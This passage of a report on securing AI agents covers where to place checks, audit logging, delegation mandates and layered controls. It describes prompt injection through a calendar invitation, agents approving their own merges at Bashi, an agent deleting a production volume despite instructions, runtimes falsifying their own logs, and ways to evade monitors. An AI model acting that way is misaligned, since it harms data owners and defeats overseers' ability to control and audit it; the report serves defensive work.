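A valid attestation can't show that the approved content was harmless. If the xz maintainer had added the missing script to the repository, the released files would have matched it, and an uncompromised build service would have signed an accurate record. Someone would still have had to notice that the code was malicious, but attestations would at least have forced the maintainer to put the script where other people could read it.

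In the more recent wfx-loot attack, the attacker committed malicious code to two projects, whose automated publishing then included it in new releases of a PHP package and a Go module. Any build record for those releases could have correctly named the repository and workflow. A layout that required a review would have exposed the missing approval, but only if the attacker couldn't approve the change from a second hijacked account. At Bashi, approvals satisfied the same kind of rule even though no second person was involved.

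An attestation is therefore no more reliable than the check it records. If an agent reviewed its own work, a signed record of that review would give the invented firm false confidence, so it makes sense for the firm to secure the merge gate first and add attestations afterwards.

### What this means for placing checks

A check only protects software that is not changed after passing it. For each check, an organisation should ask who can alter the software after the check and before the software runs. In the invented firm, an agent that can write to the build service or the container registry can change what gets deployed after the merge gate has approved the code, without touching the main branch. The firm can remove that access or verify the hash at deployment, and should preferably do both.

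Software from outside the firm needs a different check, because the firm controls only the last stage. One option is to make every machine install packages from an internal store, which accepts a new version only after it has been public for a week. The delay would give researchers time to find an attack, but a week would not have been long enough for xz or SolarWinds. The delay also would not have helped with tj-actions, where the attacker pointed old version labels at different code. The store should also record each version's hash and refuse any version whose contents have changed.

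Agents make this check more important because they install so much software. Adebayo reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's machine. At the developer rate, agents on the machines of the invented firm's 40 engineers would install almost 14,000 packages a month, not counting dependencies. Bloom has a commercial interest in a high figure, but even if it overstated the rate tenfold, there would be too many packages to approve each one by hand.

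### How far the comparison with agents holds

Most of these attacks were the work of people who meant to do harm. Agents usually cause damage by mistake, so the number of attacks doesn't indicate how often agents will get past a check. Attackers also hide their work, while an agent that makes a mistake normally leaves the record in place, as the sessions at Bashi did. Investigators can expect to learn more from that record than from a wfx-loot victim's run history.

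The comparison between supply-chain attacks and AI agents holds well for credentials. Attackers in the 2026 campaigns mostly did what their stolen credentials allowed, and an agent with a borrowed login can do the same. Forgotten access adds to the danger in both cases. GhostAction reached projects that had been inactive for a decade, and an Uber project that its original author could still write to. An agent running under that author's account would have had the same access.

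Hackread's *5,561 GitHub Repositories Hit by Megalodon Supply Chain Attack in Six Hours* describes a May 2026 attack that used sender names such as "build-bot" and "auto-ci" to pass as routine automation. Such names will stand out less to reviewers as a company's own agents and bots make more of the genuine changes.

An agent that follows planted instructions carries out an attacker's intent. If it can edit workflows, it can cause the same harm as an attacker using a stolen credential with those permissions. Most coding agents rarely need to change a workflow, so the invented firm could withhold that permission by default and have a person make those changes.

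## Recording who acted, who decided and who answers for it

When a change causes harm, an investigator needs to know which account acted, which agent session used that account, whose authority the session carried, and who decided that the action should go ahead. The same name usually applies to all four when an employee types a command, but all four may differ when an agent acts, and an ordinary access log records only the account. GitHub's records at Bashi show which account approved each merge, but for 71 merges nobody can now establish whether a person made the decision.

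Surapani and colleagues consider such actions more dangerous than actions taken without a login, because a valid credential makes them look legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

### What each log can answer

| Log | Account | Agent session | Whose authority | Who decided |
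|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Yes | Yes | The user who set the task | Approvals given in the agent's own interface |
| Authorisation server | Yes | If the token request includes it | Yes, if the token covers both user and agent | The person who approved the grant, if the server asks for approval |
| Tool gateway | Yes | If each session identifies itself | The user, if the user's login reaches the gateway | The rule applied, and the account that released a held call |
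| Database or cloud service | Yes | Seldom | Seldom | No |
| Merge gate | Author's and approver's | No | No | The approving account, but not whether a person was using it |
| Deployment check | The deployment service's | No | No | Which approvals and tests existed, and who used an override |
| Network edge | Usually just the machine | Only with a sidecar | No | The rule applied |

The runtime's log has the most complete entries, but it covers only one vendor's agent, and the runtime is reporting on itself. An organisation therefore has to join several logs.

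### One change from request to deployment

Joining logs requires an identifier that appears in more than one of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record for work that one agent passes to another. The record includes identifiers for the whole workflow, the task and the parent task, along with both agents' identities, the permissions used and the outcome. The parent task's identifier lets an investigator reconstruct the delegation chain.

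Suppose Dana, an engineer in the invented firm, asks a coding agent to change the delivery charges.

| Time | Who writes the record | Identifier | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Authorisation server | W-318 | Dana approved a grant for the agent's session |
| 10:05 | Agent runtime | W-318, task 1 | The session received Dana's request |
| 10:09 | Tool gateway | W-318, task 2 (parent: task 1) | A testing agent read 20 sample orders |
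| 10:40 | Code host | W-318, revision 7c1e | The coding agent's account opened a pull request |
| 11:25 | Code host | Revision 7c1e | Lee's account approved the change, and it merged |
| 11:31 | Build service | Revision 7c1e, container a94f | The service built the container |
| 11:50 | Deployment machine | Container a94f | The machine started the container |

No single identifier appears throughout the table. If customers complain about wrong charges, the investigator starts with container a94f, finds revision 7c1e in the build record, finds W-318 in the pull request and then reaches Dana's grant. Each step depends on a record that contains both the identifier the investigator already has and the next one.

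The 10:40 record is the easiest to lose, because code hosts don't normally store an agent's workflow. If the agent has to enter W-318 in the pull request, it may leave the number out or get it wrong. It would be safer for the gateway to open the pull request on the agent's behalf and add the number.

The chain can also break when every log appears to be in order. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao first makes the claim checkable by specifying the policy version, the emails and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The records come from the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway.

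| What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server has a person's earlier approval | This email met the policy |
| The agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email broke the policy, which disproves the firm's statement |
| The agent's entry has no identifier, and somebody lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable, because the approval may have been in the lost log |
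| The gateway delivered four emails from the account, but the agent's log has three | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the same account |

One proven exception disproves a claim about "every" email. To support the claim, the firm needs a complete record from a source the agent doesn't control. Zhao constructed these records for teaching and hasn't tested the method on a real system.

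In the invented firm, it would likewise be undecidable whether a person gave the 11:25 approval if Lee's agent could use Lee's account.

### Delegation chains and signed mandates

A delegation chain should also stop authority from growing as it passes from one agent to the next. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes a proxy for MCP calls that enforces this with signed mandates. A mandate is a file, signed by the person or organisation that grants the authority, which lists the tools an agent may use, the limits on their arguments, any other conditions and an expiry time. If the agent may delegate, it can issue a narrower mandate to another agent. The second mandate, M′, is valid under the first, M, only if

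permitted calls in M′ ⊆ permitted calls in M

conditions in M′ ⊇ conditions in M

validity period of M′ ⊆ validity period of M.

Suppose Dana's mandate lets the coding agent open pull requests and read up to 1,000 orders per call until 18:00. The coding agent gives the testing agent a mandate to read up to 100 orders per call until noon. If the testing agent asks for 500 orders in one call, the proxy refuses, although the coding agent could have read them. If Dana's mandate requires a person to confirm a call, the testing agent's mandate can't remove that requirement. The proxy checks every signature and checks that each mandate stays within the limits of the one it came from, without using a language model to decide.

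Mandato records each decision in a hash-chained log. If *r*ᵢ is a record and *H* is the hash function, the hash stored with the record is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two texts. Changing an old record changes its hash and every later one. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so Mandato would regularly have an outside service timestamp the latest state. Racioppi concedes that an operator could still suppress records before the next timestamp.

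Mandato was still being built as of August 2026, and nobody has published test results for it. The Mandato paper instead sets targets, such as recording every call even when the proxy restarts. Some working systems already produce signed, hash-chained logs, including Aegis, the tool-call checker described earlier. However, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these logs capture the agent that made a call and its session more reliably than the agents that passed the task along.

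A valid signature shows that someone used Dana's key to approve the mandate, but as Surapani and colleagues explain, it can't show that Dana understood or intended the particular action the agent later chose.

### Records that an agent can write itself

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. A hash chain exposes later changes to the log but doesn't help if the runtime writes a false entry.

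*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed with the coding agent aider that a runtime can falsify its own record and still pass verification. Dai and colleagues altered aider's runtime to omit a model reply from the record in 14 runs and to add an invented sentence in another 14. The runtime's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A separate ledger exposed the falsification in all 28 because a process outside the runtime had recorded the traffic with the model, the programs started and the files changed. In all 16 agent frameworks they audited, only the runtime wrote its record.

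A runtime's records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the runtime refuses the reply and records neither the reply nor the refusal. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs lacked calls that the model had requested. The refused calls never ran, but the records looked complete to anyone investigating what the model had attempted.

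Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. In a test with 115 altered records, a model from Anthropic noticed 49 per cent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, noticed 37 per cent and wrongly suspected 10 per cent. An automatic comparison with the ledger did far better. On new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tests used coding tasks of seven minutes or less, so the rates may differ for longer work.

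Whoever runs the ledger could also falsify it, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from those runs. Every copy matched the ledger.

The invented firm's gateway, code host and database already keep independent logs. Each week, the database logs 6,000 agent calls and the gateway logs 5,000. Comparing the two logs would reveal the 1,000 calls that went directly to the database, which neither log would reveal on its own.

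### Records held by different organisations

The firm has fewer records to compare for its 500 vendor-hosted actions a week. The agent's vendor holds the session log, the connected service holds the log of calls, and the firm may hold only the employee's original permission. The logs may use different identifiers and clocks, and one company may delete its log before another asks for it. Each company also checks only the company it deals with directly, so a service can confirm that a call came from the vendor without learning which employee asked for it.

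Surapani and colleagues found no documented system to assess for this kind of work between organisations, so they constructed an example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among agents, should keep the records coherent. This is guidance on good practice and doesn't settle legal liability. A customer can make it binding in the contract, which should require the vendor to pass on the customer's identifier, keep its logs for a set period and hand them over on request.

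Reconstructing lost information afterwards is much less reliable. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's text. It attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent in its main tests, but only 22 to 24 per cent in a harsher test that removed every agent identifier. Only the model's operator can add these signals, which show which agent wrote a text but not who authorised an action.

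### Who can be held responsible

An agent can't pay compensation or lose its job, so responsibility has to rest with people and organisations. Four parties make choices that affect the outcome.

| Party | What it controls | Useful records | Its part in the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The task and any approvals | The request and the grants the user approved | The user's machine held the token |
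| Deploying organisation | Which agents it allows, their credentials and the rules | Policy versions and access lists | The token gave access to the whole account |
| Agent vendor | How the runtime handles approvals, settings and logs | The product version and session log | The agent sent the request despite its instructions |
| Tool owner | What the tool accepts, and whether it delays or reverses an action | The service's log and the tool's definition that day | Railway's API deleted the volume immediately |

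This table shows who could have prevented the harm. Legal liability is a separate question that depends on contracts and national law. Surapani and colleagues say it is unresolved whose evidence should count when a chain crosses several organisations. The deploying organisation should expect to answer to its own customers first, because it chose the agent and issued the credentials. It may then have a claim against a vendor or tool owner, but will need records to support it.

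### Diffused responsibility in teams of agents

Dividing work among agents can also leave a problem that no agent takes responsibility for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, each had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

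No agent could meet both goals. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and a discharge cost $500, so catching 27 cases with no false alarms would still cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a problem they had found. Averaged across the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points. It fell to 4 when Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found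 harm and tried to fix it.

Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the team's score by an average of 26 points. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Without the specification, having a lead gave uneven results on two of the models. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

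The gap is more certain than its explanation, diffused responsibility. A language model classified the agents' behaviour from transcripts, with access to the outcome of each run. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were 3 to 17 points, and diffused responsibility explained them less well. All the models came from Anthropic.

The result is a good reason for a firm that divides a change among several agents to make one of them explicitly responsible for the whole change. The experiment's safety lead could edit everything, which conflicts with least privilege. The firm could instead let the lead block the merge and ask for corrections, though Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test that arrangement. A person should still answer for the lead's decisions.

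### What the EU AI Act and SOC 2 require

The EU AI Act's logging and oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. The article doesn't require hash chains, signed mandates or a shared identifier.

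artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. According to Surapani and colleagues, this includes being able to intervene and interrupt it, so a consent screen before the work begins isn't enough. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) adds a duty for the deploying organisation, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

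None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Annex III uses include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and Annex I products include medical devices and machinery (National Law Review). A coding agent that maintains an online shop would probably not be high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants might be, and the firm would have to check the Act's exemptions.

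SOC 2 may matter sooner, because customers often ask suppliers for a report. Its change-management criterion, CC8.1, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, requires an organisation to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its systems before putting them into use. It doesn't require a second approver. The organisation describes its own controls, and the auditor checks whether they meet the criterion and, in the longer type of audit, whether they worked throughout the period. If the invented firm describes its control as "a second person approves every change", a list of approving accounts won't be enough to show this.

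### Private data and unread logs

Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log is attractive to thieves because it may contain the user's task, personal data the agent retrieved and details of the agent's tokens. That personal data may belong to people who have never used the agent.

Much of this detail is unnecessary for accountability. Zhao recommends that the independent record keep only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on access and retention. In the invented firm, the gateway could record that the testing agent read 20 orders under W-318 without copying the customers' addresses. If a value may matter later, Mandato would store a hash commitment, a fingerprint the firm can use to check the original if somebody produces it. The fingerprint should include a secret random number. Otherwise, anyone could find a short customer number by trying every possibility. The drawback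 of keeping less detail is that an investigator can't recover the original value from the hash if nobody has kept it.

The other complaint, that hardly anyone reads these logs, is largely true. At one minute per action, reading the invented firm's 10,000 weekly actions would take 167 hours, or the full working time of four people. But a program can do the most useful checks. It can look for merges without a matching grant, database calls missing from the gateway's log and tasks without a parent, then send only the mismatches to a named person. Dai and colleagues' comparison program took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the form they used.

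## Choosing and combining the chokepoints

Each of the four places covers some actions that the others miss. The table compares them and adds checks inside the services as a fifth row. The coverage column gives the share of the invented firm's 10,000 weekly actions that each one covers, first by count and then weighted by harm.

| Place | Coverage in the invented firm | Information available | Main way round it | Accountability | Cost and owner |
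|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | 45%; 14% to 82% weighted | The user's request, the files read and the proposed call | An agent without the central settings | The fullest record, but for one vendor's agent | Separate rules for three products; whoever manages the laptops |
| Tool gateway | 50%; 15% weighted | The agent, user, tool and arguments | A direct connection with a stored credential | One format for every vendor's agents | One service to build and keep running; the platform team |
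| Merge gate and deployment checks | 6%; 9% weighted | The whole change and its test results | A live command, or an approval that no person gave | The approving account, but not whether a person used it | Little software but many hours of review; the engineering teams |
| Network edge, host names only | 25%; 8% weighted | The destination and the machine | An approved site that accepts data from anyone | Usually just the machine | Short lists for build machines, long ones for laptops; the network team |
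| Check inside the service | 69%; 83% weighted | Usually the account and the requested operation | An account that can change the rule | The account, but seldom the agent | Cheap if the service supports it; the owner of each service |

The rows overlap, since a database call through the gateway also reaches the database. The last row assumes that the database, the cloud provider and the connected services all limit what agents' accounts may do. It has the highest weighted coverage because it includes the 400 cloud commands. But when a permitted account sends a permitted command, the service that receives it usually can't determine whether anyone wanted that command.

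### How moving a check changes the outcome

Surapani and colleagues describe the trade-off behind this table. Moving a check from the model toward the resource makes it harder to avoid but gives it less information about the task. A sandbox is a partial exception because it is hard to avoid and has no information about what the user asked for, even though it runs right beside the agent.

Their example is a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, which gives it authority to read that week's calendar and nothing else. One invitation contains a planted instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant tries to fetch the salary from the HR system and then email it.

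A check with the full history would refuse both requests because they aren't part of the task and they come from text the user didn't write. It wouldn't have to recognise that text as an attack. If the check runs somewhere else, the outcome for the email may be different.

| Where the check runs | Information about the email | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name, the recipient and the text | It can block the email, but has no sign that the invitation prompted it. A second agent could call the email tool without passing this check |
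| In a wrapper around the email tool | The recipient | It can block all outside recipients, including any the user asked for |
| In a gateway at the email service | A valid token and an outside recipient | It has to refuse every outside email or allow this one |
| In the software that coordinates the agents | The user's request, the invitation and each step since | It refuses the email because of where the request came from, but only if the call passes through it |
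| In the email service itself | Often just the account | It can refuse a call that avoided the other checks, if its own rules forbid the email |

Surapani and colleagues conclude that an organisation needs several of these checks, because none of them both has the whole history and controls the final step. Their example is a thought experiment, though, and it makes the gateway look weaker than it has to be, because the token doesn't describe the task. If the token permitted only reading the calendar, the gateway could refuse the email without any information about the invitation. The gateway's decision is harder if the user has asked the assistant to email the summary to a client, because the token then has to permit sending and specify the recipient and, ideally, the content.

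Limits like these are easily lost on the way to the service. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver the summary to Bob as well, even though its own check worked correctly. To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang require that

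effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the approved policy allows.

The invented firm could check this by taking a policy it has approved, listing everything the resulting credential would let an agent do, and looking for anything the policy doesn't allow.

### Matching the check to the type of action

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a vendor's guide, advises putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. It also suggests identifying the most consequential action an agent can complete before someone or something else must make an independent decision. Following this advice leads to a different main check for each type of action.

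| Type of action | Main check | Reason | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible code change | Merge gate | Review can take an hour without holding up a live system | The test pipeline can reach live data, or merging automatically changes a database. Treat the change as a live action |
| Irreversible live action | The service or the tool gateway | They are the last places that can stop it | The service can delay or undo the action. A lighter check beforehand may then be enough |
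| Data leaving the organisation | Network edge plus a content check | The edge limits where data can go, but not what an agent sends to an approved site | The agent can't read anything sensitive, or no approved site accepts data from outsiders. The edge may then be enough |
| Any action by a vendor-hosted agent | The connected service | The firm can set permissions there but can't install anything on the vendor's machines | The vendor lets the agent work through a connector that the customer runs. The gateway can then check each call |

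A change should count as reversible only if its effects can be undone. A developer can revert a merged file in seconds, but that won't restore a table that the file deleted when it ran.

For live actions, the service is the better place for a simple rule that should apply to everyone, such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions. The gateway is better if the decision depends on which user made the request, or on details that the service's own permissions can't express. Deleting a production database is serious enough to justify controls in both places.

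A limit on a total also has to be enforced in a shared place. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and passes the job to two other agents, each of which may buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but together they buy two. The same thing would happen in the invented firm if its limit were one server resize an hour and each of its three vendors' runtimes enforced that limit separately. A gateway can prevent this by reserving part of the shared limit before each action, in a single step so that two agents can't reserve the same part.

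Retries can break the same limit. A purchase that times out may still have gone through, so a second attempt should carry the same identifier as the first to let the service recognise the repeat. This is harder with agents than with ordinary programs, because an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the request or switching tools, and the new request no longer matches the old one. Zhou and Zhang propose keeping the reserved amount unavailable until the service confirms what happened.

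Only some live actions need a person's approval. Surapani and colleagues suggest a narrow token and a log entry for low-risk reads, and a check at the gateway or service for medium-risk operations. They reserve fresh human approval for outside messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. This is a sensible starting list, but a company whose agents answer customers all day couldn't have someone approve every message. It could instead approve recipients and types of message in advance.

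Data leaving the organisation is the hardest type to check, because an agent can rephrase a secret before sending it. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock proposes that once a task touches protected data, the system should close some of the task's routes to the outside until the task ends. This method doesn't depend on recognising the secret. (Silverlock writes for Cloudflare, which sells network security.)

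Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night.

1. The agent requests the report, which the company's policy classes as protected.
2. The runtime holds the report back while the runtime and the network close the routes to the processor and its support desk.
3. Once every enforcement point has confirmed the change, the agent receives the report.
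4. Planted text in a ledger tells the agent to attach the account history to a support case. The runtime refuses the call, and the network would refuse a direct connection.
5. The agent posts its result to the finance team through a tool that accepts only a status and some totals, with no free text.

If any enforcement point fails to confirm in step 2, the agent doesn't get the report. The design suits routine jobs with predictable outputs. A research agent that has to read internal files and then search the web would soon get stuck. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will block harmless work too. The paper gives no test results.

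Under OpenAI's division of responsibility for vendor-hosted agents, the vendor secures the platform and keeps its customers separate. The customer decides who may use the agent, what data and applications it may reach, and which actions need approval. The invented firm would make most of those decisions in the permission settings of each connected service.

### Adding controls to the invented firm one at a time

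The hypothetical firm already has a gateway, a merge gate and an edge that reads host names. The table lists three controls to add, starting with the one that brings the most potential harm under a check.

| Control added | Actions that reach a check able to judge them | Weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 32% |
| Agents lose their cloud credentials. Restarts go through the gateway, and lasting changes become pull requests with an approved plan | 85% | 94% |
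| The database accepts connections only from the gateway and the deployment machine | 95% | 97% |
| Each connected service limits what vendor-hosted agents may do | 100% | 100% |

The first control accounts for most of the gain, whose size depends on the firm's guess that a bad cloud command does 50 times as much damage as a bad database call. With a weight of 10, weighted coverage would start at 64 per cent and rise to 88, 94 and then 100 per cent. The first control would still add the most, as it would with any weight above 2.5. Even so, the firm might restrict the database first, because that takes only two engineer-days a month and also closes the test pipeline's route.

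Even with full coverage, the checks could miss some harmful actions. An agent could still send customer records to an approved site, so the firm's fourth control should be a content check, or Silverlock's method, for agents that can read those records. This would reduce the harm that gets through without changing the coverage figures.

The fifth could be tokens that name both the user and the agent. They would mainly improve accountability, but they would also give the gateway and the database more of the context that the gateway lacked in the calendar example.

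Review takes the most time of any ongoing task. Reviewing 600 pull requests a week at an assumed 15 minutes each takes 150 hours, or 3.75 hours for each of the 40 engineers. (At the 20 minutes assumed earlier, it was five hours.) If all 400 cloud commands became pull requests too, the total would rise to 250 hours, or 6.25 per engineer. If 300 of the commands are restarts that the gateway can handle, only 100 need a reviewed plan, and the total is 175 hours, or about 4.4 per engineer.

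The firm therefore has a good reason to build narrow gateway tools for its most common cloud commands. Moving a command from review to a tool saves 15 minutes each time an agent uses it. If a tool takes 20 hours to build and replaces 40 reviews a week, it saves as much time as it took to build within two weeks. For a command that agents use twice a year, review takes less time than building a tool.

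### When two checks fail together

People often justify a second check by multiplying error rates. Suppose that two checks each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, the share that both miss is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that a single cause disables both. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives a formula for this case, in which γ is the probability of the shared cause:

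γ + (1 − γ) × 0.01 = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6 per cent.

Out of 100 harmful actions, about six would get through instead of one. (Each check misses 10 per cent of harmful actions when the shared cause is absent.)

Adding a third check with the same miss rate would lower the figure only to 5.1 per cent, and no number of further checks could bring it below 5 per cent. Keeping the original two checks but reducing the chance of the shared cause from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would lower the figure to 2 per cent. An organisation with two reasonable checks should therefore look for what could make both fail before it adds a third.

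| Shared cause | What can fail together | How to separate the checks |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator credential | The merge gate, the gateway's rules and the database's permissions, if one account can change them all | Use a different administrator account for each, and keep all of them away from agents |
| One policy decision point | Every enforcement point that relies on it | Refuse actions when it doesn't respond, and keep a few fixed rules in the service itself |
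| One mistaken rule or data label | Every check that applies it | Have the service's owner set an independent limit |
| Similar reviewing models | An AI reviewer at the merge gate and an AI check on tool calls | Pair a model with fixed rules |

The administrator credential is the most familiar of these. At Bashi, agents used an account that could both approve changes and suspend the approval rule, so a second rule that the same account controlled would have added little protection. The policy decision point is a risk in Silverlock's design, where the runtime and the network share one set of rules and one record of the task. Silverlock requires both to refuse actions if that shared system fails, which deals with an outage, but both will still apply a wrong rule.

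Reviewing models also share mistakes, as Yang (2026) found in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Yang tested a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules and several AI judges on 560 agent actions that should be blocked.

| Pair of checks | Each one's miss rate | Both miss, if independent | Both missed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

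Judges from different vendors shared their mistakes about as much as judges from the same vendor. This is partly because some actions are hard for any model to judge, but Yang couldn't establish how much this explains, with estimates ranging from 32 to 62 per cent. Software engineers have met the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents and also found substantial overlap in their failures.

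Yang also found that improving one check doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Adding rules for cloud commands reduced the fixed rules' miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, counting a referral to a person as a miss. But a panel of three AI judges would have stopped every additional action those rules caught anyway. The useful measurement is therefore how many harmful actions get past all the checks.

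These results are a good reason to pair a model with fixed rules, but not to rely on the 1.3 per cent figure. Nobody in the test was trying to evade the checks, and someone who knows the rules can word an action so that no rule matches it. The rules alone missed 53 per cent on a set of actions in areas they weren't written for, such as cloud identity. Yang detected no link between the rules' errors and the judges' in the main test, but doesn't claim to have shown that they are independent. The rules and the judges shared many more of their mistakes on another team's collection of risky commands. Both kinds of check read the same text, so the study compares methods of checking rather than places to check.

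### Network first, tools first, agents first or layers everywhere

People who agree on most of this still disagree about where to start. Tran and colleagues would start with the network. That works for the invented firm's build machines but doesn't cover its internal database.

The best test results support starting with tools. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe a proxy that checks each tool call and removes protected records and fields from the reply. They work at Redpanda, which has a production version of the system, so this is a vendor's view. They ran 3,621 trials with four models on simulated versions of the business tools Jira and ServiceNow. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison,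 the failure rate fell from 57.6 per cent without the proxy to 0.2 per cent with it.

The agents also completed fewer tasks, 60.9 per cent with the proxy compared with 79.1 per cent without it. But the share of trials in which they completed the permitted work safely rose by about 22 percentage points. In four trials, the agent worked out a protected value it had never received, and in another it learned something from the number of rows returned. The tests left out human approval and the write controls used in production, so they are better evidence for controlling what agents read than for preventing irreversible actions.

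The argument for starting with agents is that the runtime has the most context and, as *ActPlane* (2026) notes, handles the agent's access to the command line, files and network. Kaptein and colleagues, two of whom work for a vendor of such controls, add that rules about a task's history needn't be slow. Instead of rereading the whole history at each step, their engine updates a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity of data read so far and whether a person has given approval. The main objection for the invented firm is that controls in the runtime would miss the 5,500 of its 10,000 weekly actions that come from outside its managed agents.

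Google, another vendor, would make access decisions at each resource. Its Beyond Zero model authorises every action by a person or agent, instead of granting access to a whole application. This comes closest to complete mediation, but a customer can't achieve it alone. InfoQ (2026) points out that providers of online software would have to let customers set permissions for individual actions, and that smaller security teams would struggle with false alarms and auditing.

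Surapani and colleagues, OpenAI and Silverlock all recommend some form of layering. The general argument is that no single protection is reliable enough alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this argument about AI safety techniques. But layers add delay, and when several teams run checks, it can be unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

The delay depends on the kind of check. Surapani and colleagues estimate that detailed reasoning about a task's authority could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds per call. For a job with 200 tool calls, three such checks per call at 100 milliseconds each would add a minute, while three checks as fast as Aegis, at about 8 milliseconds each, would add about five seconds. The model would need at least 200 seconds for the job, so delay is a good argument against running several slow checks on every call but a weak one against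 fast rules. Kaptein and colleagues save further time by running any check that depends only on the agent's identity once, at registration.

Unclear ownership is the stronger objection. If the gateway team assumes the database has its own limits, and the database's owner assumes the gateway enforces them, nobody may have written the rule. Another problem, which Surapani and colleagues note, is that the people who run tools bear the burden of detailed checks while others get most of the benefits. They also note that developers avoid the approved route if it is harder to use than the unapproved one.

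In Millstone and colleagues' design, the data's owner sets the most that any agent may do, and the team that runs an agent can only narrow it. In the invented firm, the database's owner might allow agents to read up to 1,000 rows per call, and the team that runs a support agent could reduce this to 100. If the agent later needed 500 rows, its team could raise the limit itself, but only the database's owner could allow 2,000.

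This works only if a refusal includes the rule that caused it. OpenAI recommends that operators be able to see which control blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. For every rule, the invented firm could record a named owner and an example of a harmful action that only that rule would stop. If the owner of a slow check can't give an example, the firm should consider removing the check unless it is a backup for a more serious failure.

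## Testing the controls and keeping them working

A new rule may block legitimate work that nobody anticipated, and people who lose time to a wrong refusal soon look for a way around the rule. It is better to find such mistakes before enforcing the rule.

### Introducing a rule in stages

*VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions against fixed rules, suggests this order:

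1. **Observe.** The control logs each action and blocks nothing.
2. **Shadow.** The control also works out what it would have decided, and reviewers examine the cases where this differs from existing practice.
3. **Block the clearest cases.** Narrow rules take effect for types of action the organisation understands well. Ambiguous actions still go to a person.
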